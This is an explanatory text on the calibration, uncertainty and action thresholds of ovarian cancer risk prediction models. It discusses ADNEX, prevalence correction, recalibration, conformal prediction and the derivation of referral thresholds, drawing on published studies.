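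Researchers often omit calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk models in heart surgery, notes that it is the measure most often missing from machine-learning studies across medicine, including some that claim external validation.

### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. The least strict, mean calibration, requires only that the average predicted risk equal the share of women who have the disease. Researchers often express it as the ratio of observed to expected cases (O:E), where the expected number is the sum of the predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) applied ADNEX to 894 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour. The predicted risks added up to about 353 malignant tumours, but pathologists found 434. The ratio was 1.23, so the predicted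 risks were too low on average.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Weak calibration therefore adds a check on how widely the predictions are spread. Statisticians make this check in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), by fitting an equation to the women's outcomes:

log-odds of cancer = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds

To estimate the calibration intercept, analysts fix the slope at 1 and find how far all the predictions need to shift. The intercept should be 0, and a positive value means that the predicted risks are too low. To estimate the calibration slope, they let both the intercept and the slope vary. The slope should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, which is typical of a model that has fitted the noise in its training data. A slope above 1 means that the predictions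 are too moderate.

Among the 894 women, ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, close to ideal, and an intercept of 0.81. Adding 0.81 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.25, so in this group a predicted risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) corresponded to an actual risk of about 20% (odds of 1 to 4).

A doctor who takes a predicted risk at face value assumes that the model is moderately calibrated. This means that 10% of women with a predicted risk of 10% have cancer, and that predicted and observed risks also match at every other level. A calibration intercept of 0 and slope of 1 do not guarantee this, because they describe a straight-line fit and the true relationship may be curved.

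Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to match the observed cancer rate within every patient profile, meaning every combination of the classifier's inputs. Suppose that 200 women have a predicted risk of 10% and 20 of them have cancer. The prediction is right for the group as a whole. But if 100 of the women are past menopause and 16 of the 20 cancers are among them, the risk is 16% for those women and 4% for the rest. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), concluded that strong calibration occurs "only in utopia". Researchers can still check calibration separately in a few important groups, such as women before and after menopause.

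### How to read a calibration plot

A calibration plot shows the predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share of women who had cancer on the vertical axis. If the two agree everywhere, the curve follows the diagonal. The curve runs above the diagonal where cancer was more common than predicted and below it where cancer was less common. When predictions are too moderate, the curve starts below the diagonal and ends above it. For ADNEX in the 894 women, the curve ran above the diagonal almost throughout.

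Researchers can draw the calibration curve by sorting women into groups, often ten of equal size, and plotting one point for each, or by fitting a smooth line. Grouping is easier to follow, but women with very different risks may share a group, which is a serious drawback in screening. Among 100,000 screened women, the tenth with the highest predicted risks contains 10,000 women, so a single point would combine the few who might have surgery with thousands who would not. The plot matters most near the risk at which doctors would act, so readers should check how many women that part represents and how wide the confidence interval is there.

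Machine-learning papers often give a single number instead, the expected calibration error (ECE). Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, calculates it by cutting the scale from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width. In each bin, the gap is the difference between the average prediction and the share of patients with the disease. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each bin:

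ECE = sum over bins of (patients in bin ÷ all patients) × |share with disease − average predicted risk|

Because of the weighting, the ECE is not very informative when nearly everyone's risk is tiny. Suppose a classifier gives 100 of 100,000 screened women a risk of 50%, though only five of them have cancer, and gives everyone else an accurate risk of 0.065%. The only predictions that could lead to surgery are ten times too high. But those women make up 0.1% of the total, so the gap of 45 percentage points adds just 0.00045 to the ECE, and the classifier would appear very well calibrated.

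The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for none), depends heavily on prevalence. Giving everyone the group's average risk scores 0.25 if half the group has cancer, but 0.0007 if 70 in 100,000 do. A low Brier score in screening is therefore no evidence that a classifier works.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

A classifier's risks reflect how common cancer was in its training data. If half the women in the data had cancer, the risks will suit a population in which half of all women have it. The correction uses the same odds calculation as a positive test result. A woman's odds of cancer after a test are her prior odds, meaning the odds before it, multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often her measurements occur in women with cancer than in women without it. So:

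model odds = training prior odds × likelihood ratio

new odds = true prior odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the likelihood ratio and leaves the correction:

new odds = model odds × (true prior odds ÷ training prior odds)

A classifier published in October 2026 shows how large the correction can be. Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026), in *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction*, used data on 78,209 women from PLCO, an American trial of screening for prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer. Of these women, 518 had ovarian cancer. Because an algorithm trained on all the women might have learned to call everyone healthy, the researchers kept the 518 with cancer and drew 518 of the other 77,691 at random, discarding more than 99% of the women without cancer. They trained on 828 of these 1,036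 women and tested on the other 208. Their best classifier had an AUC of 0.84, with a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 84%.

The prior odds were 518 to 518, or 1, in the training data and 518 to 77,691, or about 0.0067, in the whole cohort. A score of 80% is equivalent to odds of 4. Multiplying by 0.0067 adjusts for the cohort's prior odds and gives odds of about 0.027, or a risk of 2.6%. A real risk of 10% would correspond to a score of about 94%.

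The study had no fixed prediction horizon, so the 2.6% can't be read as a woman's chance of developing cancer over one year, ten years or any other stated period.

Another problem is the classifier's most important input, a woman's own report that she had previously had ovarian, tubal or peritoneal cancer. Shuffling the answers to this question reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points, compared with two for the next most important input. The paper treats the answers as information from before the diagnosis. But screening is not meant to find women who have already had the disease. If some women answered after the trial had diagnosed them, their answers revealed the outcome, and the AUC of 0.84 is too high.

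### When the correction fails

The prevalence correction assumes that the classifier is calibrated in its own sample and that only prevalence differs between that sample and the women who will use it.

The PLCO classifier was poorly calibrated even on its own sample. Its calibration intercept was almost perfect at 0.002, but its slope was 2.45, so the predicted log-odds must be multiplied by 2.45 to match the outcomes in the test set. This turns a score of 80% into 97% and a score of 20% into 3%. The original scores were therefore far too close to 50%. Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi write that the slope shows the risk was higher than predicted, but this is true only of scores above 50%. Below 50%, the risk was lower than predicted. A possible cause is the regression that combines the outputs of the two underlying algorithms, since its standard settings pull predictions towards the average.

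Correcting the slope first and the prevalence afterwards turns a score of 80% into a risk of 17% instead of 2.6%. The table gives both versions. Its last column applies the prevalence correction to a model used in screening after being trained on 431 cancers and 133 controls, the numbers in the metabolite study by Ban and colleagues.

| Classifier's score | PLCO classifier, corrected for prevalence only | PLCO classifier, corrected for slope and prevalence | Model trained on 431 cancers and 133 controls, at a prevalence of 0.07% |
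|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.17% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 0.66% | 0.66% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 2.6% | 17% | 0.09% |
| 90% | 5.7% | 59% | 0.2% |

For a woman with a score of 80%, the two PLCO columns give figures on opposite sides of 10%, a threshold doctors often use for ovarian masses, and neither figure is fit to guide surgery. Correcting the slope is better in principle, but the slope comes from only 208 women, and the calculation assumes that the same straight line holds at every score.

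In the last column, the training prior odds were 431 to 133, or 3.24, and the true prior odds are about 0.0007. A score of 90% corresponds to odds of 9. Adjusting these for the true prior odds gives 9 × 0.0007 ÷ 3.24, or about 0.0019. The woman's risk is therefore about 0.2%, or one in 500.

Even that figure is correct only if nothing but prevalence changes between the study and screening. Women with cancer would need to have the same range of measurements in both settings, and so would women without it. The PLCO cohort meets this condition because its controls were drawn at random from the same trial. The metabolite study does not meet it because it compared healthy controls with women whose cancer was already diagnosed. Its likelihood ratios would be different in screening, and adjusting for prevalence could not correct them. If the test were worse at separating women with and without cancer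 in screening, a score of 90% would mean a risk even closer to the average of 0.07%.

Some researchers balance their data by adding artificial patients instead of discarding real ones. A popular method, SMOTE, creates each new case by blending the measurements of similar real cases. Liu found that the prevalence correction does not work after SMOTE, because the artificial cases change both the number of patients with the disease and the pattern of their measurements.

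Liu also measured how much discarding patients can worsen calibration. In a data set with 70 negative cases for every positive one, random undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this increase to the small size of the remaining training set, about 50 cases. But the experiment behind this explanation compared undersampling with another balanced random sample of the same size, which is nearly the same treatment. Raising the share of positive cases from 1.4% to 50% could produce an error that large by itself.

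The simplest solution is to train on the data without balancing it. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, cites earlier work in which models trained on unaltered data were at least as well calibrated as those trained on balanced data. The latter overestimated risk, and standard methods could not fully correct them afterwards.

### Recalibration

If a hospital has recorded predictions and outcomes for enough of its own patients, it can correct the predicted risks without knowing why they were wrong. This correction is called recalibration, and it needs patients who were not in the training data.

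The mildest form of recalibration changes only the intercept, which moves every prediction up or down by the same amount in log-odds. The prevalence correction does this too, but calculates the shift from two known prevalences instead of from patients' outcomes. Logistic recalibration estimates a new intercept and a new slope, so it can also spread the predictions out or draw them together. Platt scaling, a similar method from machine learning, fits an S-shaped curve that converts a classifier's scores into risks. Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It fits a staircase and gives the same risk to everyone on a step. It can correct bends in the calibration curve that the other methods miss, but with few cancers the steps will partly reflect chance.

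Across Liu's five data sets, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of models trained with SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025. Both results were lower than the 0.052 for models trained on unaltered data, but Liu did not recalibrate those models.

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) show in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that Platt scaling may be appropriate after undersampling if it could have calibrated the same model trained on the full data. Undersampling shifts the log-odds by a constant. Platt scaling can reverse this exactly if it works on log-odds and an S-shaped curve can correct any other fault in the model. Many classifiers produce scores on a different scale, and fitting a curve directly to those scores may leave errors.

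The main obstacle to assessing calibration is the small number of cancers. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. At a prevalence of 70 per 100,000, a screening programme would have to test about 286,000 women to include 200 with cancer. The whole blood-test arm of UKCTOCS detected only 212 cancers. A triage clinic where 5% of masses are malignant would need 4,000 women.

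With less data, a hospital can estimate the intercept and slope, or the intercept alone. Even estimating the intercept requires more than a few cancers. With 25 observed cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the hospital's O:E ratio would run from about a third below the estimate to almost half above it.

Recalibration cannot repair poor ranking, however much data is available. All these methods convert scores to risks so that a higher score never gets a lower risk. If a woman with early cancer scored below a woman with endometriosis, recalibration cannot reverse their order, though isotonic regression might give them the same risk. OvaWatch, for example, gave four of ten cancers very low scores. Recalibration could give an accurate risk for women with such scores, but that risk would be low, including for the four women with cancer. If a classifier could not rank women at all, correct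 recalibration would give every woman the average risk.

Recalibration can also make an improved model look worse. When Van Calster and colleagues (2024) recalibrated ADNEX on the 894 women, the calibration curve moved closer to the diagonal, but accuracy at a 10% threshold fell markedly. The predicted risks had been too low, so correcting them moved more women above the threshold, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. Accuracy gives missed cancers and false alarms equal weight, although a doctor who acts at a 10% risk considers a missed cancer worse than a false alarm.

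### How well ADNEX is calibrated in new hospitals

ADNEX has had more external testing than most models in this field. It is based on data from 5,909 women who had surgery at 24 centres in ten countries. It uses the woman's age, her CA125 level, six ultrasound features and whether the hospital is a specialist cancer centre. Including the type of hospital roughly corrects for prevalence, since malignant masses are more common at cancer centres. A second version leaves out CA125.

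Most studies have tested how well models rank tumours by risk, rather than their calibration. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 external validation studies covering 17,007 tumours and reported a pooled AUC of 0.93 in women who had surgery. Only four of the studies reported calibration, and only one gave a calibration intercept and slope for these women, which was too few to pool. Three of the four calibration plots showed predicted risks close to the observed ones, and the fourth showed slight underestimation. A later review, *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* (2025), covered 11 studies comparing ADNEX with the older RMI score. It pooled AUC, sensitivity, specificity and clinical utility, but not calibration.

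The best evidence comes from *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* (Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues, 2020). The study covered 4,905 women at 17 centres and, unlike most studies, included women whose doctors monitored the mass instead of removing it. For ADNEX with CA125, the calibration slope was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.25) and the intercept was 0.19 (just below zero to 0.40). With an intercept of that size, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of about 12%, an error that would rarely matter to a patient.

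However, calibration differed between hospitals, though less for ADNEX with CA125 than for the other models in the study. Doctors recorded a malignant tumour in 10% of the women in Malmö and in 44% of those at one centre in Milan. The study's proposed explanation is that the hospitals saw different mixtures of tumours, which the model's inputs only partly capture. Measurement differences could also contribute, since laboratories use different CA125 kits and two operators may measure the same mass differently.

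Calibration also depended on how doctors managed the mass. Among the 1,958 women who had at least one follow-up scan, about 2% had a malignant tumour, and ADNEX overestimated the risk. Van Calster and colleagues (2020) had expected this, because the developers had used data only from women who had surgery. For many of the monitored women, the final diagnosis came from later scans rather than a pathologist, so the size of the error is uncertain. Among the 894 women who all had surgery, nearly half had malignant tumours, and ADNEX underestimated the risk.

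A change in prevalence would produce errors in the same direction as these, with predicted risks too high where cancer is rare and too low where it is common. But prevalence can't be the whole explanation, because *Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)* (Sundar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that ADNEX's risks were too low in a group where only about 6% had ovarian cancer.

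A hospital therefore can't assume that ADNEX's published calibration applies to its own patients, and even good local calibration may drift as referrals change. Few hospitals see enough malignant tumours to draw a precise calibration curve of their own. Rome recorded the most of the 17 centres in the 2020 study, with 173 in just over three years. Most hospitals would have to pool their data with others or settle for estimating a calibration intercept and slope.

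## How uncertain one patient's prediction is

Calibration is measured across groups of women, so a doctor cannot tell even from a well-calibrated risk of 10% how far to trust that figure for one patient. A different algorithm, or the same one trained on another hospital's records, might have given her 4% or 25%.

### Two women with a predicted risk of 50%

Imagine two women who each have an ovarian mass and a predicted cancer risk of 50%. The first is 60 and has a common kind of mass. The training data included 200 women much like her, and 100 of them had cancer, so the 95% confidence interval for her risk runs from 43% to 57%. The second is 24 and has an unusual mass. Only four women in the training data resembled her, and two of them had cancer, so her interval runs from 7% to 93%.

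The first woman's uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance, because women with the same measurements can have different diagnoses. More records of the same kind would not reduce it, though a new kind of test might. Her doctor can act on the figure because every value in the interval is far above the 10% at which doctors commonly refer a woman to a cancer surgeon. The second woman's uncertainty is mainly epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge. Her risk could be below 10%, in which case an operation might remove an ovary unnecessarily. She needs an expert's scan before anyone decides on surgery, and her doctor should tell her that the 50% estimate is little better than a guess.

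*Effective sample size* (2023) proposes reporting how many similar patients a prediction is effectively based on. Here, that number is 200 for the first woman and four for the second. The review *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* describes a related distinction between conflicting evidence and a lack of evidence, which it suggests clinicians may find easier to interpret.

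### One woman, six algorithms

Counting similar patients assumes that the model has the right idea of similarity, and different algorithms have different ideas. Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues (2023), in *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy*, measured how much this matters. They trained six algorithms on the 5,909 women whose data had produced ADNEX, using ADNEX's nine predictors:

- standard regression
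- ridge regression, which pulls the weights towards zero
- a random forest, which averages many decision trees
- XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it
- a neural network
- a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates the diagnoses

Each algorithm estimated the probability that a tumour was benign, borderline, stage I, stage II to IV, or a cancer that had spread from elsewhere. The researchers built every model with and without CA125. They then applied the models to 3,199 other women recruited by 25 centres between 2012 and 2015. All the women had surgery within 120 days of their scan, so pathologists examined every tumour.

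The algorithms ranked the women about equally well. With CA125, the AUC for telling benign from malignant tumours was 0.92 for four of them, 0.90 for ridge regression and 0.89 for the support vector machine. At the 10% threshold, all six were about equally useful for choosing whom to refer. Calibration varied more, with the random forest and XGBoost the best calibrated and the support vector machine the worst.

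The algorithms often gave widely different predictions for the same woman. The highest and lowest estimates of the chance of a benign tumour were at least 20 percentage points apart in 29% of women (31% without CA125) and at least 30 points apart in 16%. XGBoost and the neural network, both with CA125, put 3% of women on opposite sides of the 10% threshold, or about 100 of 3,199. The neural network and the support vector machine, both without CA125, did so for 30%, or about 960. Referral for these women would depend on the choice of algorithm.

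The higher figures are partly due to the support vector machine. The 29% is based on the two most extreme of six estimates, so a single badly calibrated algorithm can inflate it, and a hospital that checked calibration would not have chosen the support vector machine. However, every algorithm used the same predictors, and Ledger and colleagues expect the estimates would have differed more if each algorithm had selected its own.

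Two models can both be perfectly calibrated and still give the same woman different predictions. In an invented example, one model uses only whether she has passed menopause, and the other uses only whether her mass contains solid tissue.

| Group of 100 women | Women with cancer | Risk from the menopause model | Risk from the solid-tissue model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After menopause, solid tissue | 32 | 18% | 20% |
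| After menopause, no solid tissue | 4 | 18% | 4% |
| Before menopause, solid tissue | 8 | 6% | 20% |
| Before menopause, no solid tissue | 4 | 6% | 4% |

Of the 200 women past menopause, 36 have cancer, exactly the 18% predicted, and the other predictions are just as accurate for the groups they describe. Yet for half of the 400 women, the models disagree about whether the risk is above or below 10%. Ledger and colleagues' algorithms all used the same nine measurements but combined them differently, which led to similar disagreement.

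A model that used both features would do better here, but a third feature would divide the groups again. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that a truly individual risk does not exist, because each patient belongs to countless groups and her risk depends on which one the model uses. They don't see this as a reason to abandon prediction models. A hospital can sensibly adopt a model that improves decisions on average, even if another equally good model would lead to different decisions for some women. But a doctor shouldn't present the result to a woman near the threshold as a fact about her body.

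### How far more data would help

Barreñada and colleagues also measured how much of the disagreement would disappear with more training data. They started with 1,122 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour in Leuven and set 100 aside as test patients. From the rest they generated a synthetic data set of 100,000 to allow large training samples. They combined 33 ways of building a model, six ways of handling the measurements, and training data from three hospitals, giving 594 scenarios. For each scenario they trained models on 100 random samples, which produced 59,400 predictions for every test patient, and they repeated this at three sample sizes.

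The table compares these results with those of 100 models that differed only in their random training sample. The spread is the width of the range containing the middle 95% of one woman's predicted risks. The second column in each pair gives the average share of models that put a woman on the opposite side of the 10% threshold from the majority.

| Women in each training sample | Spread, only the sample varied | Models in the minority | Spread, everything varied | Models in the minority |
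|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 6% | 46 points | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 2% | 41 points | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 1% | 39 points | 11% |

With a sample of 10,000 women, which women happened to be included hardly affected a patient's predicted risk, but the choice of method, measurements and hospital mattered nearly as much as before. For one test patient, the predicted risks covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 1. The average AUC, the usual measure of performance, was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row, so it did not reveal how much individual predictions varied.

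The 39-point spread probably overstates how much predictions would differ among models that a careful hospital would consider. Some of the 59,400 models were poor, with AUCs as low as 0.83 and predictions that would have led to worse decisions than using no model. Barreñada and colleagues still think their study understates the overall uncertainty, because they always used the same six predictors and their hospitals varied little in how they took the measurements. In their sample, 37% of patients had cancer. In screening, where cancer is much rarer, the spread in percentage points would be far smaller, but the relative spread could still be large. A risk that could be 0.02% or 0.5% varies by less than half a point, yet the higher figure is 25 times the lower one.

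### Refitting, ensembles and dropout

Researchers can measure some of this uncertainty by refitting a model on resampled data, a technique known as bootstrapping. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) describes the steps. The researcher draws N patients at random, with replacement, from the original N, so some appear several times and others not at all. She repeats every step of the original model development on this sample, including any selection of predictors, and uses the new model to predict each original patient's risk. She does all this at least 200 times. The spread of a patient's predictions shows how much they depend on who happened to be in the training data.

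Riley and Collins refitted models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack and compared their predictions with those of the original model. When they trained on 40,830 patients, the predictions differed by an average of 0.3 percentage points. When they trained on 300 patients, of whom 21 died, the average difference was 3 points, and a patient with an original predicted risk of 50% could receive a new prediction anywhere from about 10% to 80%. Software settings also affected the size of the difference. For a random forest trained on 752 patients, the average difference was 4.7 points with default settings, and restricting the depth of the trees cut it to 1.9 points.

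Taking uncertainty into account can change the predicted risk. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5% or more. The fitted equation puts his risk at 5.1%, but the average over refitted models is 4.7%, and by that estimate he would decline the biopsy. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) notes that averaging refitted models also makes individual predictions more stable.

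Neural networks trained on the same data can give different results because training starts from random weights. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found that neural networks' predictions varied more than those of logistic regression, and that decisions were reversed mostly near the threshold. A wide interval therefore matters most when it crosses the threshold. An interval from 30% to 95% is very imprecise, but if the referral threshold is below 30%, every value in it would lead to a referral.

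Developers can use this variation by training several networks, called an ensemble, averaging their predictions and treating the disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less computation because it needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same patient's data through the network many times and measure how much the predictions vary.

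The two methods can give very different uncertainty estimates. In *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025), where networks outlined breast tumours on scans, the average epistemic uncertainty was 0.002 with dropout, 0.013 with an ensemble and 0.019 with both. These figures are of little use until someone has checked that more uncertain predictions are wrong more often.

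In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, Keerthana and Hussain (2026) checked whether a network that sorts patients into five genetic-disease groups made more errors when its predictions were more uncertain. The network misclassified ten of 150 test records. Six errors were in the most uncertain third of predictions and three were in the least uncertain third, leaving one in the middle third. Ten errors are too few to establish a pattern, and the records may not have come from real patients.

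Researchers have begun to use these methods for ovarian tumours. *Integrative multi-stage deep learning framework for ovarian tumor ultrasound classification* (Alsubai, Almadhor and Al Hejaili, 2026) adds Monte Carlo dropout to a network that classifies tumours on scans. The network was 91.9% accurate in cross-validation, but that doesn't show that its confidence estimates are reliable.

*Predicting Response to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy in Ovarian Cancer from CT Baseline* (Pastori, Fati and colleagues, 2026) examines the individual errors of a network tested on only 54 patients. The network predicts whether chemotherapy given before surgery will shrink a tumour by at least 30%, not whether the patient has cancer. Many of its correct but low-confidence predictions were for tumours that had shrunk by close to 30%, where the label was nearly arbitrary. Its confident errors had no such explanation.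 These are more dangerous, because the doctor cannot tell from the output that the prediction might be wrong.

### Bayesian models and unfamiliar patients

The developers of a Bayesian model start with a range of plausible values for each weight, and the training data make some values more probable and others less. The model therefore gives each patient a distribution of possible risks. Riley and colleagues describe one such model, by Fanconi and colleagues, that predicts which cancer patients will need acute care after starting chemotherapy. Its predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for patients from other ethnic groups, a difference that a single risk per patient would not have shown.

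Bootstrapping and standard Bayesian models treat the algorithm, the measurements and the hospital as fixed. They therefore measure the kind of uncertainty that fell to 4 points in Barreñada and colleagues' study and leave out most of the rest. A narrow interval from a large data set may show only that one particular model's prediction is precisely estimated.

All the refitted models may also give the same wrong prediction for a patient unlike anyone in the training data. Developers can guard against this by measuring how much a new scan or set of blood results differs from the training examples. This check might flag a scan from an unfamiliar machine, or a pregnant patient, since the data used to develop ADNEX included no pregnant women. How well it works probably depends on the setting. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) examines this in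 fetal ultrasound, comparing different tasks and kinds of unfamiliar image.

A model can still be wrong about a patient who resembles those in its training data. For example, an early tumour that releases little protein may resemble hundreds of benign masses in that data. If that is why OvaWatch missed some cancers by a wide margin, neither an ensemble nor a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have flagged them.

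### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses instead of a margin of error, with a guarantee of how often the sets will include the right one. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, set out the standard method. The developer first chooses an acceptable error rate, α, such as 5%. She then takes n patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data and calculates a score for each:

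score = 1 − predicted probability of the patient's true diagnosis

A high score means that the model gave the truth a low probability. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the cut-off, q, which is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis that satisfies

1 − predicted probability of that diagnosis ≤ q

The guarantee is then

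probability that the set includes the true diagnosis ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a triage clinic calibrates on 999 women with an error rate of 5%. The cut-off is then the 950th-lowest score. If that score is 0.70, a woman's prediction set includes any diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A woman with a predicted cancer risk of 20% gets "no cancer" alone, a woman at 80% gets "cancer" alone, and a woman at 40% gets both. If the cut-off were below 0.5, a woman with a risk near 50% would get an empty set.

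The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new woman could equally well have been any of the women in the calibration group. If so, her score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions and has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. This is true even if the predicted risks are wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of retinal disease, one network's unadjusted prediction sets almost never contained the right answer. Conformal prediction brought the share that did close to the target.

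A guarantee about sets is less informative when there are only two diagnoses. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) points out that a 90% guarantee could be met by giving 90% of patients both diagnoses and the other 10% only the wrong one. The two women with a predicted risk of 50% might both receive the answer "cancer or no cancer", although one needs a surgeon and the other a better assessment.

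### Why an overall guarantee fails in screening

The 95% guarantee holds on average over everyone tested. If 70 of 100,000 screened women have cancer, a program that always predicted "no cancer" would be right for 99.93% of the women, so it would meet the guarantee while missing all 70 cancers.

The same weakness appears in real data. Singh and colleagues applied conformal prediction to 15 data sets with one outcome less common than the other, aiming for sets that included the true outcome in 90% of cases. On average, the standard sets included it in only 30.5% of cases with the less common outcome. Mehrtens and colleagues found that sets for skin images included the right diagnosis more often than the target for harmless moles and less often than the target for melanoma. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026), which concerns tests of drug molecules, reports that sets included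 the true class for only 4.2% of rare-class cases on the most unbalanced data.

The remedy is to calculate one cut-off from women with cancer and another from women without it. The guarantee then applies to each group separately:

probability that the set includes the true diagnosis, among women with that diagnosis ≥ 1 − α

In Singh and colleagues' tests, this raised the figure for the less common outcome from 30.5% to 92.2%, but it also raised the share of cases without a single answer from 12.5% to 38.3%.

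For two diagnoses, the separate cut-offs are one risk level that 95% of women with cancer reach and another that 95% of healthy women do not exceed. Like recalibration, conformal prediction therefore cannot improve how a classifier ranks women by risk. If many healthy women have predicted risks at or above the first level, their prediction sets will include "cancer".

Setting the cut-off for cancer also requires at least 19 women with cancer, because the position (n + 1) × 0.95 must not exceed n, the number of such women. With fewer, every woman's set must include "cancer" to keep the guarantee. With exactly 19, the cancer with the lowest predicted risk alone determines the cut-off. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration groups. If many hospitals each used 19 cancers, about one in seven would have sets that included "cancer" for fewer than 90% of women who had it (0.9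 to the power of 19 is 0.135). At 70 cancers per 100,000 women, a programme would need to screen about 27,000 women to include 19 with cancer, and about 141,000 to include the 99 needed for a 99% guarantee. A triage clinic where 5% of masses are malignant would need 380 and 1,980 women, respectively.

A 95% guarantee for healthy women is too weak for screening. It allows 5% of them to receive "cancer" as their only answer, and at that rate the PPV would be little more than 1% even if the classifier found all 70 cancers.

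The guarantee may not hold for patients who differ from those used for calibration. Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated a network on tissue images from some hospitals, and it missed its target on images from others and when they changed the proportions of the two diagnoses. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals solved the first problem. Using a separate cut-off for each diagnosis would solve the second, provided that nothing except the proportions had changed. However, cut-offs based on the large tumours seen at a referral centre would give no assurance about the small ones that screening is meant to find.

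The ovarian studies by Barreñada, Alsubai and Pastori and their colleagues use refitting, dropout and the network's own confidence rather than conformal prediction. The closest tests of conformal prediction are in neighbouring fields. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* applies it to cervical smears. In *PersonalizedUS*, Dos Santos, Buzatto and colleagues apply it to breast lesions on ultrasound and aim for a guarantee that holds among similar patients, which is closer to what a woman wants to know. Triage researchers could test conformal prediction on ovarian masses with data they already have, since the ultrasound comparison by Christiansen and colleagues included roughly 1,090 women with malignant tumours.

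## The risk at which a doctor should act

Doctors often refer a woman with an ovarian mass to a cancer surgeon if her predicted risk of cancer is 10% or more. That 10% is an action threshold, the lowest predicted risk at which a doctor takes a given step. The right threshold depends partly on how bad a needless referral is compared with a missed cancer, so it cannot be chosen from tumour data alone.

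### What the threshold is not

Some writers call an action threshold a clinical significance threshold, but it is unrelated to statistical significance. A p-value below 0.05 means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time if the two groups did not differ. The level of a blood protein can differ between women with and without cancer at p < 0.001 even if no level of the protein raises a woman's risk to 1%.

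The edge of a laboratory's normal range is not the risk at which a doctor should act. Laboratories usually set that range to cover about 95% of healthy people, without considering what a doctor would do about a result outside it. For CA125, British doctors long used a single cut-off of 35 units per millilitre. Funston, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *Could Ovarian Cancer Prediction Models Improve the Triage of Symptomatic Women*, point out that this figure did not come from evidence in general practice. The same reading implies a different risk at different ages. *Suspected cancer* (2026), an evidence review by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service in England, cites records of women whose family doctors had ordered the test. Among those with a reading of 35 or more, about 2% of women under 50 had invasive ovarian cancer,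 compared with 12.5% of women aged 50 and over.

The default cut-off of 0.5 in classification software is the third number that can be mistaken for the action threshold. Above 0.5, cancer is more likely than not, but a doctor who waited for that level of risk before referring a patient would be treating a needless referral as just as bad as a missed cancer.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a woman's risk of cancer is p. Let B be the benefit of acting if she has cancer, compared with not acting, and let H be the harm of acting if she does not. Acting does more good than harm on average when

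p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H ÷ (H + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. At a threshold of 10%, H is one ninth of B, so the doctor treats one missed cancer as equal to nine needless referrals. If ten women each have a risk of exactly 10%, referring all of them helps, on average, the one with cancer and harms the nine without it, and the benefit to the one equals the total harm to the nine. A threshold of 3% equates one missed cancer with about 32 needless referrals, and a threshold of 1% with 99.

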